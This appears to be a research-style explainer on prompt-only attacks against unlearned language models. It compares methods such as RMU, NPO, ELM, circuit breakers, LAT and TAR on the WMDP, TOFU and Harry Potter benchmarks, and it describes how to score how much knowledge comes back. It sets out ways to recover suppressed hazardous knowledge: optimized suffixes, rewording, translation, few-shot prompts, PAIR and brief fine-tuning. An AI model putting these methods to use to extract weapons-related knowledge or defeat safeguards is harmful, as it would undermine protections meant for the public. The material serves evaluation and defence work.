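# Prompt-only attacks on unlearned language models: optimized suffixes, few-shot prompts and translation

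## What unlearning promises and what a prompt-only attack tests

Machine unlearning methods aim to make a trained model lose a chosen part of what it has learned, without retraining it from scratch. The idea grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data too, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as unsettled.

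The surest way to comply is to delete the records from the training data and train again, which is rarely practical for a large language model. Meta's Llama-2-7b, a small model by current standards, took more than 184,000 hours of graphics-processor time to pretrain. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used about one hour to train it to forget the Harry Potter novels. Unlearning methods save this time by starting from the finished model, called the base model, and adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. They use a forget set, which is text containing the knowledge to remove, and usually a retain set, which is text containing the knowledge to keep. The result is called the unlearned model.

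Developers have three main reasons to want unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worry about expertise that could help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consider a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. Eldan and Russinovich were concerned with copyrighted books. These motives call for different results. A deletion request is about whether the data still influence the weights, a copyright complaint is often about what the model prints, and the concern with weapons expertise is whether anyone can get the knowledge out.

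### Unlearning and refusal training

Developers already train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes how a model responds to a type of request but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the model's refusals) can extract it. Li and colleagues propose unlearning as the remedy, since a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model no longer contains.

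Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested that promise on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They compared two unlearned versions. One was made with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text, and the other with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes hazardous answers less probable. They also trained a third version only to refuse questions on the same subjects. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, the base model scored 64.4% and the three altered versions scored between 27.9% and 29.9%.

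For each version of the model, the researchers then ran an automated search for a string of text to place before every question. With these strings, the RMU model's score rose to 53.9%, the refusal-trained model's to 49.0% and the NPO model's to 46.0%. Because refusal training fell between the two unlearning methods, Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does. NPO resisted most of their other attacks better than the other methods did, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 58.1% to 52.1%.

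### Suppression and removal

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) illustrates the central distinction, between suppressing information and removing it, with the year the World Health Organization was founded, which is 1948 and not 1949. Suppose an unlearning method has stopped a model from answering correctly. If the weights still contain the year but something keeps it out of the output, the method has suppressed the information. If the method had removed it, the weights would look no different had the true year been 1949, and nobody could work out the answer from them with any tool.

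Deeb and Roger define removal formally. Let Y be the correct answer, treated as a random variable, let θ be the weights after the original training, and let U be the unlearning process. The information has been removed if I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, since a model that knows roughly what an organization is can already rule out a prehistoric founding date.

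A second common standard, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls true forgetting, is that the model should behave like one trained from scratch without the forget set. A model that meets this standard may still output information from the forget set. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without one person's phone number could still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like from the others.

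Relearning speed shows how far suppressing knowledge falls short of never having learned it. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an RMU model regained the base model's performance on the forgotten material within 50 steps of further training, while a model never trained on the material needed 350.

A prompt-only attack tries to recover knowledge by changing only the text given to the model. Because the weights stay fixed, the attack cannot add knowledge to them. If an unlearned model answers correctly more often than guessing or inference would explain, and the prompt did not contain the answers, then the knowledge was still in the weights. One such success is enough to prove that unlearning suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) raised the accuracy of unlearned models by rewording questions or putting five worked examples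 before them, in the most extreme cases more than tenfold.

The condition about the prompt matters most for computer-optimized strings, since a long enough search can find text that forces a particular output. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by using universal attacks, in which one string must work on many different questions and so cannot supply the answer to each.

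A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Che and colleagues observe that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe, so no tester can try them all, and the worst behavior found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. For example, Li and colleagues used a standard search for adversarial suffixes to attack a 34-billion-parameter model unlearned with a forerunner of RMU. After 2,500 steps and more than seven hours, the model still produced gibberish, whereas the same search had succeeded against the base model in under 50 steps. They took this as a sign of resilience, though they had tested only one question from each of two subjects. Łucki and colleagues later adapted the search to the way RMU works and recovered most of the score that Zephyr-7B had lost through unlearning.

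Suppression may still be good enough for some purposes. Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require removal, and that a model could in principle resist every jailbreak with the knowledge still in its weights. But they argue that, in practice, testers have repeatedly overestimated resistance to jailbreaks because it is so hard to measure. Bogen and colleagues argue that whether suppression is enough for legal purposes depends on the statute and on circumstances such as whether only unusual, adversarial use would expose the material.

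### The test beds

Most of the evidence comes from three tests. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of four-option questions written by specialists in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous knowledge and leave out anything the specialists judged too sensitive to publish, so the score measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly. To check this measure, Li and colleagues tested models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Studies of attacks mostly use the 1,273 biology questions, known as WMDP-Bio. Another 1,987 questions cover cybersecurity, but the gap between base and unlearned models is much smaller on these, which leaves less for an attack to recover.

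For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. A developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on all of them, which means giving it a short round of extra training, and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, testers can make a comparison that isn't possible with real knowledge. They fine-tune a second model on only the remaining authors and compare the unlearned model with this one, which was never trained on the forgotten authors.

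The Harry Potter task is the oldest of the three. Eldan and Russinovich trained Llama-2-7b to continue passages from the books as a model never trained on them might. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the series, its familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The model still leaked a few details, such as listing Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, though it attributed the school to a nonexistent "Harry Hex" series. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that their forget set, built around the books, had missed knowledge from other sources. They released the model and invited others to attack it.

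The tests differ in where the model's knowledge came from. Models learn WMDP's subject matter during pretraining, their initial training on a large body of text, but learn about TOFU's fictional authors only through fine-tuning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups the Harry Potter task with TOFU. That fits a second experiment by Eldan and Russinovich, who added the books to the training data of a smaller model, Phi-1.5. It does not fit their better-known experiment with Llama, which had learned about Harry Potter in pretraining.

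Results may not carry over between facts learned in pretraining and facts added by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger chose facts that give no clue to one another, split them in two, retrained the unlearned model on one part and tested it on the other. For facts from pretraining, the model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the base model had after the same retraining. For randomly generated birthdays, which they had added by fine-tuning, the figure was below 35% with two of the three unlearning methods. The model had therefore recovered almost none of the birthdays, since one that had never seen them could score up to 31.2%. With the third method, RMU, it recovered most of them.

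One likely explanation, from *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), is that fine-tuning adds fairly isolated facts, which a method can remove by reversing the fine-tuning, while pretraining connects facts to everything else the model knows. Consistent with this, *PULSE* (2025) found that unlearning fine-tuned knowledge removed at most about 10% of a model's general ability, while unlearning pretrained knowledge removed over 90%. Both papers studied models that handle images as well as text, so the figures may differ for text-only models. Even so, a method that is robust on TOFU may not be robust on WMDP.

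### Three levels of access

What an attacker can try depends on how the developer has released the model.

| Level of access | What the attacker changes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out | The wording of the prompt | A closed API, where the provider keeps the weights and customers send text over a network |
| Weights for the search, text for the attack | The prompt, using calculations on the weights to choose the string | Open-weight or leaked models, including a hosted service that runs the same weights |
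| Weights or activations | The model itself | Open-weight or leaked models; a fine-tuning API allows changes to the weights through the provider |

Unlearning is most likely to work at the first level. Li and colleagues propose that a provider serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the base model for vetted users such as virologists and security professionals. Even with closed APIs, some return the probabilities of possible next tokens along with the text.

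At the middle level, an automated search finds optimized strings, which are added to the prompt as suffixes or prefixes. The attack still counts as prompt-only because only text reaches the model. A person who holds the weights has little reason to limit themselves to prompts, since Che and colleagues found that changing the model took less computation than the best prompt searches. Optimized strings are therefore a practical threat mainly to services that run public weights but let users send only text. They are more widely useful as a test, because a universal string can expose knowledge without teaching the model any.

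Attacks that change the weights or activations are called tampering attacks, and the most common is brief fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues needed only ten examples from the retain set, none of them about the hazardous material, to bring their RMU model back to 61.6% on WMDP-Bio. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), fine-tuning on 400 examples of ordinary instructions raised the success rate of attacks on an unlearned model to about 40%, and the paper recommends its method only for deployments where nobody fine-tunes the model afterwards. Unlike the publisher of open weights, the provider of a fine-tuning API can defend against this by running unlearning again after each customer's training, before it serves the model.

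### Two questions to ask of any method

How much knowledge an attack recovers depends as much on the model and the attack as on the unlearning method. The string that Łucki and colleagues found recovered about 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed from Zephyr-7B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best of five prompt attacks that Che and colleagues tried recovered about 18%.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of recovery test can change which unlearning method looks better. The results of Che and colleagues include an example. Under the best prompt attack, a model unlearned by gradient difference, a variant of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set, reached only 27% on WMDP-Bio, while the RMU model reached 34%. Under the best tampering attack, the gradient-difference model reached 67% and the RMU model 57%. The gradient-difference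 model had also lost much of its ability to write fluent text, which may partly explain why prompts recovered so little from it.

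## How each unlearning method changes the model

Most unlearning methods continue the model's training for a short time with a new objective, which has two terms:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model moves away from its old behavior on the forget set. The retain loss stays low as long as the model behaves as before on the retain set, and the developer chooses λ to balance the two losses. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of certain output text, while RMU and representation rerouting disrupt activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. The loss covers only the training text, so knowing how a method changes the model gives some idea of which prompts the unlearning might not affect.

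### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Let p be the probability that a model gives to a text y after a prompt x. Ordinary training minimizes the prediction loss, −log p. Gradient ascent (GA) maximizes this loss on the forget set, or equivalently minimizes

L_GA = E[log p]

where E is the average over the forget set. The model learned these examples by gradient descent, so climbing back up the same loss should roughly undo what it learned.

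The GA loss can keep improving indefinitely because log p has no lower limit. Cutting an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion improves the loss as much as cutting it from nearly 1 to one in a million. The steps don't get smaller either, because the gradient of log p with respect to the model's score for the right answer is 1 − p, which is close to 1 once the answer has become improbable. In ordinary training, p approaches 1, so the gradient shrinks toward zero.

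In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that gradient ascent (GA) soon reduced the model's general usefulness to zero and its output to gibberish on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They call this catastrophic collapse. The model briefly came to resemble one that had never seen the forgotten authors, but then diverged from it. Stopping early can prevent the collapse, but the right moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern. They also proved that for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, GA moves the weights away from their starting point at a constant rate.

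Gradient difference adds a retain term, usually the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. In *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), making a model forget ten TOFU authors lowered its usefulness score from 0.62 to 0.00 with GA alone, but only to 0.56 with gradient difference. However, the forget term has no lower limit, and the retain term protects only the abilities that the retain text exercises. On questions about the forgotten authors, a statistical test could still easily distinguish the gradient-difference model from one trained without data on those authors.

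A collapsed model fails under every prompt, so its resistance to attack is not evidence that the knowledge is gone. If training stops before collapse, another prompt may still elicit the fact, because GA directly lowers the probability of y only after the prompts in the forget set. The reduction can spread to other prompts because the model uses the same weights for all of them, but nothing in the loss guarantees this.

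On WMDP-Bio, unlearning depends on such spreading even to make the model fail the plain query. The forget set is biology papers, but the test is multiple-choice questions, which *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes as a qualitatively different task. Even if making the papers improbable causes the model to fail the questions in one format, it may not do so in another, so rewording the questions is an obvious attack to try against GA.

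### Negative preference optimization and its variants

NPO keeps the direction of GA but weakens the push on each example as the model forgets it. It adapts direct preference optimization, a common way to train chat models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answer and treated the forget-set text as the rejected one. If p_ref is the probability that the base model gave to that text, the loss is

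L_NPO = (2/β) × E[log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)]

where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. As p falls toward zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. The gradient is the same as GA's except that each example has a weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

Training starts from the base model, so at first p equals p_ref, the weight is 1 and NPO takes the same step as GA. As an example becomes less probable, its weight shrinks, while examples the model still reproduces keep a weight near 1.

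For example, let β = 0.1 and suppose that training has reduced log(p/p_ref) to −20, making the text about 485 million times less probable than before. Then (p/p_ref)^β = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135, and the weight is 2 × 0.135 / 1.135 ≈ 0.24, so NPO's gradient on this example is still about a quarter of GA's. The drop per token is much smaller than the drop for the whole text, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Over an answer of 40 tokens, a log-ratio of −20 means that each token has become about 39% less probable on average. The weight does not fall to 0.01 until the log-ratio reaches about −53.

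As β goes to 0, both p^β and p_ref^β go to 1, so every weight goes to 1 and NPO turns into GA. The loss gives the same result. With s = log(p/p_ref), and for small β,

(2/β) × log(1 + e^(βs)) ≈ (2/β) × log 2 + s

The first term is a constant, and s differs from log p only by log p_ref, which training does not change, so only the GA loss remains. A larger β makes the weight shrink sooner.

In the logistic-regression setting where GA drifts at a constant rate, NPO's drift grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. NPO also did better on TOFU, where Zhang and colleagues had Llama-2-7b-chat forget 20 authors. With a retain term, it was the only method they tried that both preserved most of the model's usefulness and made the model statistically hard to tell from one trained without those authors. When asked about a forgotten author, the unlearned model gave fluent but false answers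 with the same sentence patterns as the true ones.

The retain term also contributed to the forgetting. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 made the model more like the retrained one, but raising it to 5 reversed part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while the NPO term removes the particular facts that fill them.

If they are right, an NPO model still processes the question correctly and gives the right kind of answer, but with a different fact in it. After the training prompts, the true fact may be only modestly less probable than the alternatives, and worked examples or related facts in a new prompt could make it the most probable answer again. NPO also makes smaller updates on an example once its text is improbable after the training prompt, even if the text remains probable after other prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not test any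 of this and named adversarial prompts as a subject for future work.

Fan and colleagues found a further weakness in NPO's comparison with the base model. In the first pass through the forget set, nearly every weight is close to 1, so NPO initially does some of the same damage as GA. For a given p, a higher p_ref also makes the weight smaller, so NPO trains less strongly against the facts that the base model had memorized best. In their tests on TOFU, forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half. Forget quality is a p-value, and 1 means that the test finds no difference from a retrained model. Names, dates and other well-known short facts should therefore be among the easiest things to recover from an NPO model.

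Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the base model from the formula. It replaces log(p/p_ref) with (log p)/|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, which changes the weight to

w′ = (1/|y|) × 2p^(β/|y|) / (1 + p^(β/|y|))

SimNPO pushes harder on short answers from the beginning than NPO does. On the ten-author task, forget quality rose from 0.79 with NPO to 0.99 with SimNPO, while usefulness hardly changed. But SimNPO still acts only on the probability of training text after training prompts, so in principle a new prompt can get around it in the same way.

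OrthoGrad, which *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) introduced, changes the direction of each training step instead of its size. The algorithm computes g, the average gradient on a batch of forget examples, and then a separate gradient for every example in a retain batch. From g it subtracts the part that lies along any of the retain gradients:

g⊥ = g − Σ ⟨g, q_i⟩ q_i

Here the q_i are perpendicular unit vectors that span the retain gradients. A small step along g⊥ leaves the loss on each of those retain examples almost unchanged. Earlier methods compared g only with the average retain gradient. Opposing gradients cancel out in that average, so the comparison could miss a step that increases the loss on one of the examples.

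OrthoGrad protects only the knowledge that the retain examples cover. For *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) used GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe, expert-level biology questions on subjects close to the hazardous ones. The base Zephyr-7B answered 98% of them correctly, and the OrthoGrad version answered 36%. The projection may also protect knowledge that the developer wants to remove. If a hazardous fact and a harmless one depend on the same weights, OrthoGrad can't change those weights in a direction that would hurt the harmless one. A prompt that leads the model through harmless material might then still reach the hazardous fact.

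### Representation misdirection

RMU leaves the output probabilities out of its loss and works on the activations at one chosen layer. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as

L = E‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α × E‖h(x_R) − h_frozen(x_R)‖²

In the first term, h(x_F) is the activation at that layer on forget text. Training pushes it toward c·u, where u is a fixed random vector of length 1 and c sets the target's length. In the second term, h(x_R) is the activation on retain text, and h_frozen(x_R) is the activation of an unmodified copy of the base model on the same text. This term keeps h(x_R) close to h_frozen(x_R), and α sets its strength.

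In the forerunner of RMU, Li and colleagues recorded the model's activations after a prompt that called it a novice at a hazardous subject and after one that called it an expert. They then pushed the activations in the direction of the difference between the two. RMU replaced this direction with a random one, which has no particular meaning.

Li and colleagues computed the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it. In the version that Che and colleagues attacked, these were layers 5, 6 and 7 of a 32-layer Llama model, so the other 29 layers kept the base model's weights.

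Those three layers have to produce a constant vector for one kind of text and normal activations for another, so they must compute something that separates the two. In effect, RMU builds a topic detector that replaces the information flowing through the layer with noise when a text resembles the forget set. Other text passes through, and the rest of the network processes it as before.

Dang and colleagues analyzed how the replacement affects the model's output. They assumed that training had succeeded, so that the activation for every token of a forget text is c·u plus a small random error. Using a linear approximation of the later layers, they showed that the scores for possible next tokens then follow a normal distribution whose center depends on c·u and not on the question. Only the error contains information about the question, if any remains. With little information to distinguish one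 answer from another, the model responds with low confidence and often with nonsense. The same noise leaves a gradient-based search for attack strings without a useful signal, which helps explain RMU's early reputation for robustness.

RMU is sensitive to the choice of layer. Dang and colleagues found that the forget term fails to converge if the activations on forget text are longer than c, which made RMU less effective in the middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, scales c to the length of the activations and works at most layers. They also found that disrupting the output by the same amount takes more noise in later layers.

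The detector's behavior depends on how the forget and retain texts differ. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget set and general Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They had also collected a retain set of harmless biology texts, but found that unlearning worked better with clearly different retain text, which did not reteach what the forget term was removing. But papers and encyclopedia articles differ in vocabulary and style as well as subject, so a detector trained on them can respond to any of these differences.

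As a result, an RMU model also reacts to harmless topics close to the hazardous material. Li and colleagues' forerunner of RMU preserved the model's college biology but removed much of its introductory virology. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on Diamant and colleagues' safe questions from 98% to 47%, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell by only about one point. But other methods also cause such losses. NPO lowered the same model's score on the safe questions to 26%, so the losses alone do not show that a detector is causing them.

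The knowledge in the later layers may therefore be intact, so an attacker's prompt may only need to get the question past the early layers. Lay vocabulary, another language or a long harmless introduction might make a hazardous question look less like the forget set, but which of these works has to be tested. The detector does, however, carry over from research papers to plain multiple-choice questions, so it responds to more than the style of a journal article.

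### ELM and representation rerouting

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) returns to the contrast between novice and expert but applies it to output probabilities. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, train the model on forget text to match the distribution

P_erased(x) ∝ P(x) × (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

where P is the base model, the two conditions are short introductions that attribute the text to a novice or an expert, and η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose that η = 1 and that the base model gives a technical term a probability of 0.30, which becomes 0.40 after the expert introduction and 0.10 after the novice one. The target multiplies 0.30 by one quarter. An everyday word that both personas would use equally often keeps its probability, apart from rescaling, so the model can still write fluently on the subject. A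 retain loss keeps the original predictions on other text, and smaller models also train on passages sampled from the target distribution, to keep their writing coherent. The training changes small add-on matrices, called low-rank adapters, in the early layers. Because the base model can imitate a novice without losing any knowledge, ELM may teach a role that another prompt could undo. Gandikota and colleagues did put expert introductions before some of the training text, so merely calling the model an expert should not be enough.

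Representation rerouting, or circuit breaking, is related to RMU. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* to interrupt harmful answers in general, and Che and colleagues later used it for unlearning. The forget loss is ReLU(cos(h, h_orig)), where h and h_orig are the new and original activations on the unwanted text and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training turns the new activation until it is at right angles to the old one, so the method needs no random target and no tuning of the target's length. A retain loss, weighted more heavily as training goes on, keeps other activations close to their original values. Zou and colleagues argue that the defense does not depend on the attack, because any successful prompt has to produce the activations that lead to the harmful answer. This holds only if the training examples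 cover those activations well and no other activations can lead to the answer. The original tests probably overstated the method's robustness, since Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke the defense in every case by altering the vectors that represent the input tokens.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Latent adversarial training (LAT) and tamper-resistant training (TAR) include an attack in the training. In LAT, the attack makes small changes to the model's activations. These changes take less computation to find than adversarial text because activations are continuous, so a search can follow the gradient directly. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests, LAT needed less than 1/700 of the computation of a method that searched for adversarial suffixes during training.

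Let f be the part of the network that turns a prompt x into activations and g the part that turns activations into output. With y as the desired output and L as the training loss, LAT solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

In the untargeted form, the inner problem finds the change δ to the activations, of size at most ε, that does the most harm. The outer problem adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves well despite that change. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted form, in which the inner problem has its own loss and finds the δ that makes a particular unwanted output most probable.

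LAT is an addition to another unlearning method. To combine it with RMU, Sheshadri and colleagues insert δ just before the layer where RMU acts, and only on forget text. In each training step on a forget passage, a gradient search first finds the bounded δ that best restores the model's ability to predict the passage. Then, with δ in place, the RMU loss trains the weights to send the activation to the random vector. If RMU is a topic detector, LAT trains it to respond even when something has pushed the activations back toward normal.

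They also combined LAT with a version of gradient ascent whose forget loss is bounded because it uses log(1 − p) rather than log p. On Zephyr-7B, this version alone lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 62.5% to 37.4% under the plain query, and adding LAT lowered it further to 26.9%. They think their results support, but do not yet confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind an unwanted behavior.

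LAT may give some protection against prompts, because a prompt can influence the later layers only through the activations. A model that withstood every possible change to the activations would therefore withstand every prompt. But LAT covers only changes smaller than ε around the activations of its training passages, and translating a question or adding several worked examples could move the activations much further.

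TAR defends against someone who fine-tunes the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first apply an ordinary safeguard, which may be an existing unlearning method, and then repeat the following loop:

1. Starting from the current weights, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for a number of steps to bring the hazardous knowledge back.
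2. The algorithm measures how confidently the attacked model predicts hazardous text.
3. It adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the attacked model would be less confident.
4. In the same update, a retain term preserves the model's predictions and activations on harmless text.

In symbols, TAR minimizes

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) denotes the weights after the simulated fine-tuning and the average is over different attackers. Computing the exact gradient would mean differentiating through the attacker's whole training run. TAR avoids this by treating the attacker's change to the weights as a fixed offset, so that it can apply the gradient from the attacked model directly to the original weights.

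Tamirisa and colleagues use L_TR to maximize entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. With this objective, the defense eventually held throughout the simulated attack. When L_TR instead maximized the attacker's prediction loss, the model learned to make that loss explode during the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

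For TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues consider only attackers who fine-tune the model, not those who use jailbreak prompts. If a TAR model resists prompt attacks, that resistance comes from the initial safeguard or is a side effect of the later training. LAT's simulated attacks change activations rather than prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues used Spanish questions and jailbreak prompts only to evaluate a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. Neither LAT nor TAR trains on translated or few-shot prompts, so any resistance to them would have to come from generalization.

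### Damage to general ability

Che and colleagues applied most of these methods to the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using biology papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They saved eight versions during each training run and reported the one with the best balance between low WMDP-Bio accuracy and preserved ability. For TAR, they also considered a version that its developers released. The table gives the results under the plain query. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, and MT-Bench is a graded test of conversation, here on a scale of 0 to 10.

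| Model | Weights that training changes | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 70% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | Low-rank adapters | 25% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | Layers 5–7 | 26% | 59% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | Layers 5–7 | 32% | 60% | 7.1 |
| ELM | Low-rank adapters | 24% | 59% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | Low-rank adapters | 26% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | All layers | 28% | 54% | 1.2 |

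The WMDP-Bio scores are all within eight points of one another, but the models differ greatly in their other abilities. The TAR and gradient-difference models often failed to write fluently. The unbounded loss would explain this for gradient difference. TAR's loss is bounded, but the method changes every layer and trains for high uncertainty, and in this comparison its retain term did not preserve fluency.

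The same method can produce different results because the developer chooses the layers, the strength of each term and the length of training. After Gandikota and colleagues applied RMU to the same Llama model, it scored 46.2% on WMDP-Bio, 20 points more than Che and colleagues' version. An attack that raises a model's WMDP-Bio score to 46% may therefore have recovered a great deal from one RMU model and nothing from another. Diamant and colleagues used RMU on two other models and found that it lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by about one point but Llama-3-8B's by 20 points, from 60% to 40%.

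## How to score recovery without being misled

An attack's raw score means little by itself. A model that answers half the questions correctly may have regained most of what it lost, or it may have scored almost as well before the attack. To find out, a tester can work through four steps:

1. Put the plain query to the base model and the unlearned model, using the same questions and the same marking rule.
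2. Develop the attack on one set of questions and run it on another.
3. Run the attack on harmless questions too, to check that the prompt has not simply stopped the model from working.
4. Calculate how much of the lost score came back, and how much of that could be chance.

The recovery fraction expresses the result as a share of the loss:

recovery fraction = (score after attack − unlearned score) ÷ (base score − unlearned score)

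Suppose the base model scores 65%, unlearning lowers this to 30%, and an attack raises it to 50%. The attack has recovered 20 of the 35 lost points, or 57%.

A result above 100% is a sign that something other than recovered knowledge is raising the score, and smaller results can be inflated in the same way. The best prompt attack that Che and colleagues ran on their base model raised its WMDP-Bio score from 70% to 75%, although that model had unlearned nothing. Some prompts evidently improve a model's test performance in general. A cautious tester can allow for this by using the base model's score under attack as the ceiling.

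### Answers in the wrong format

A multiple-choice score depends on how the tester reads the answer. The tester can read the model's printed text and accept only A, B, C or D, or compare the model's logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next token) for the four letters. The second method counts the letter with the highest logit as the answer, even if the model would have printed nonsense.

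Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, compared the two on unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. Only about 40% of the RMU model's answers had a valid format, and about 40% of those were correct. Scoring the rest at chance gives

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%

This is close to the model's logit score of 30%. If the tester marks invalid answers as wrong instead, the model scores only 14%. An attack could then double the score just by making the model print a random letter in place of each invalid answer. A milder version of this happened when Jang and colleagues translated the questions into Hindi. In one of their two translations, valid answers rose from 37% to 52% and the printed-answer score from 14.3% to 17.6%, while the logit score stayed at 30%.

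Jang and colleagues suspect that formatting explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge. The more than tenfold gains that Doshi and Stickland reported are a likely example, because a score can rise that much only if it starts below 10%, well under what guessing would give.

Bad formatting could also hide knowledge if the model knew the answer but failed to print the letter. This seems unlikely for RMU, because when the model's printed answer was invalid, the letter with the highest logit was correct 25.2% of the time, no better than guessing. When the format was valid, the model's accuracy was 39%, well above chance but far below the base model's 66.5%. RMU may therefore completely disrupt the model's ability to answer some questions and only partly disrupt it for others.

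ELM's low score has a different cause from RMU's. Averaged over the reworded prompts that Jang and colleagues tried, about 90% of ELM's answers had a valid format, but only about 30% of those were correct. Its total is almost the same as RMU's, at 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 25% = 29.5%, but very little of the loss comes from formatting. ELM usually picks a wrong letter, which fits its training to predict what a novice would write. The knowledge was still there, since putting a passage of irrelevant Hindi text before the questions raised the score to 57.3%.

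Scoring by logits can also mislead. Diamant and colleagues, who use only this method, report a score of exactly 24.67% on WMDP-Bio for several combinations of model and prompt. The most likely reason is that the model ranked the same letter highest on every question. If so, the prompt had stopped it from choosing between the options, and the score doesn't show how much knowledge the model retains.

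Multiple-choice results can also differ from what a model reveals in free-form answers. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may choose the wrong option but give away the hazardous fact in its explanation. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for an NPO model, which chose the right option on 42.5% of the biology questions, although a judge model found almost no leakage in its free-form answers.

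### Prompts that contain the answer

Universal attacks are the usual protection against prompts that supply the answer. Che and colleagues optimized theirs on 64 questions they had set aside. A universal prompt could still induce a general test-taking habit, which is one reason to run it on the base model too.

Attacks that write a new prompt for each question can reveal the answer in the prompt. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), one language model writes a prompt, the target model responds, a judge scores the response, and the first model uses the score to revise the prompt. Diamant and colleagues tried PAIR on WMDP and found that the attacking model, which had knowledge of the subject, kept helping the target. Sometimes it stated the answer in the text before the question. They could deal with this by having the judge check whether the response merely repeated a fact from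 the prompt. In other cases, the attacking model only described a related process or setting, which made one option look more plausible than the others. They found no reliable way to filter out these hints, so they dropped PAIR from their benchmark. Che and colleagues could use PAIR because they had it search for a single prompt for all questions.

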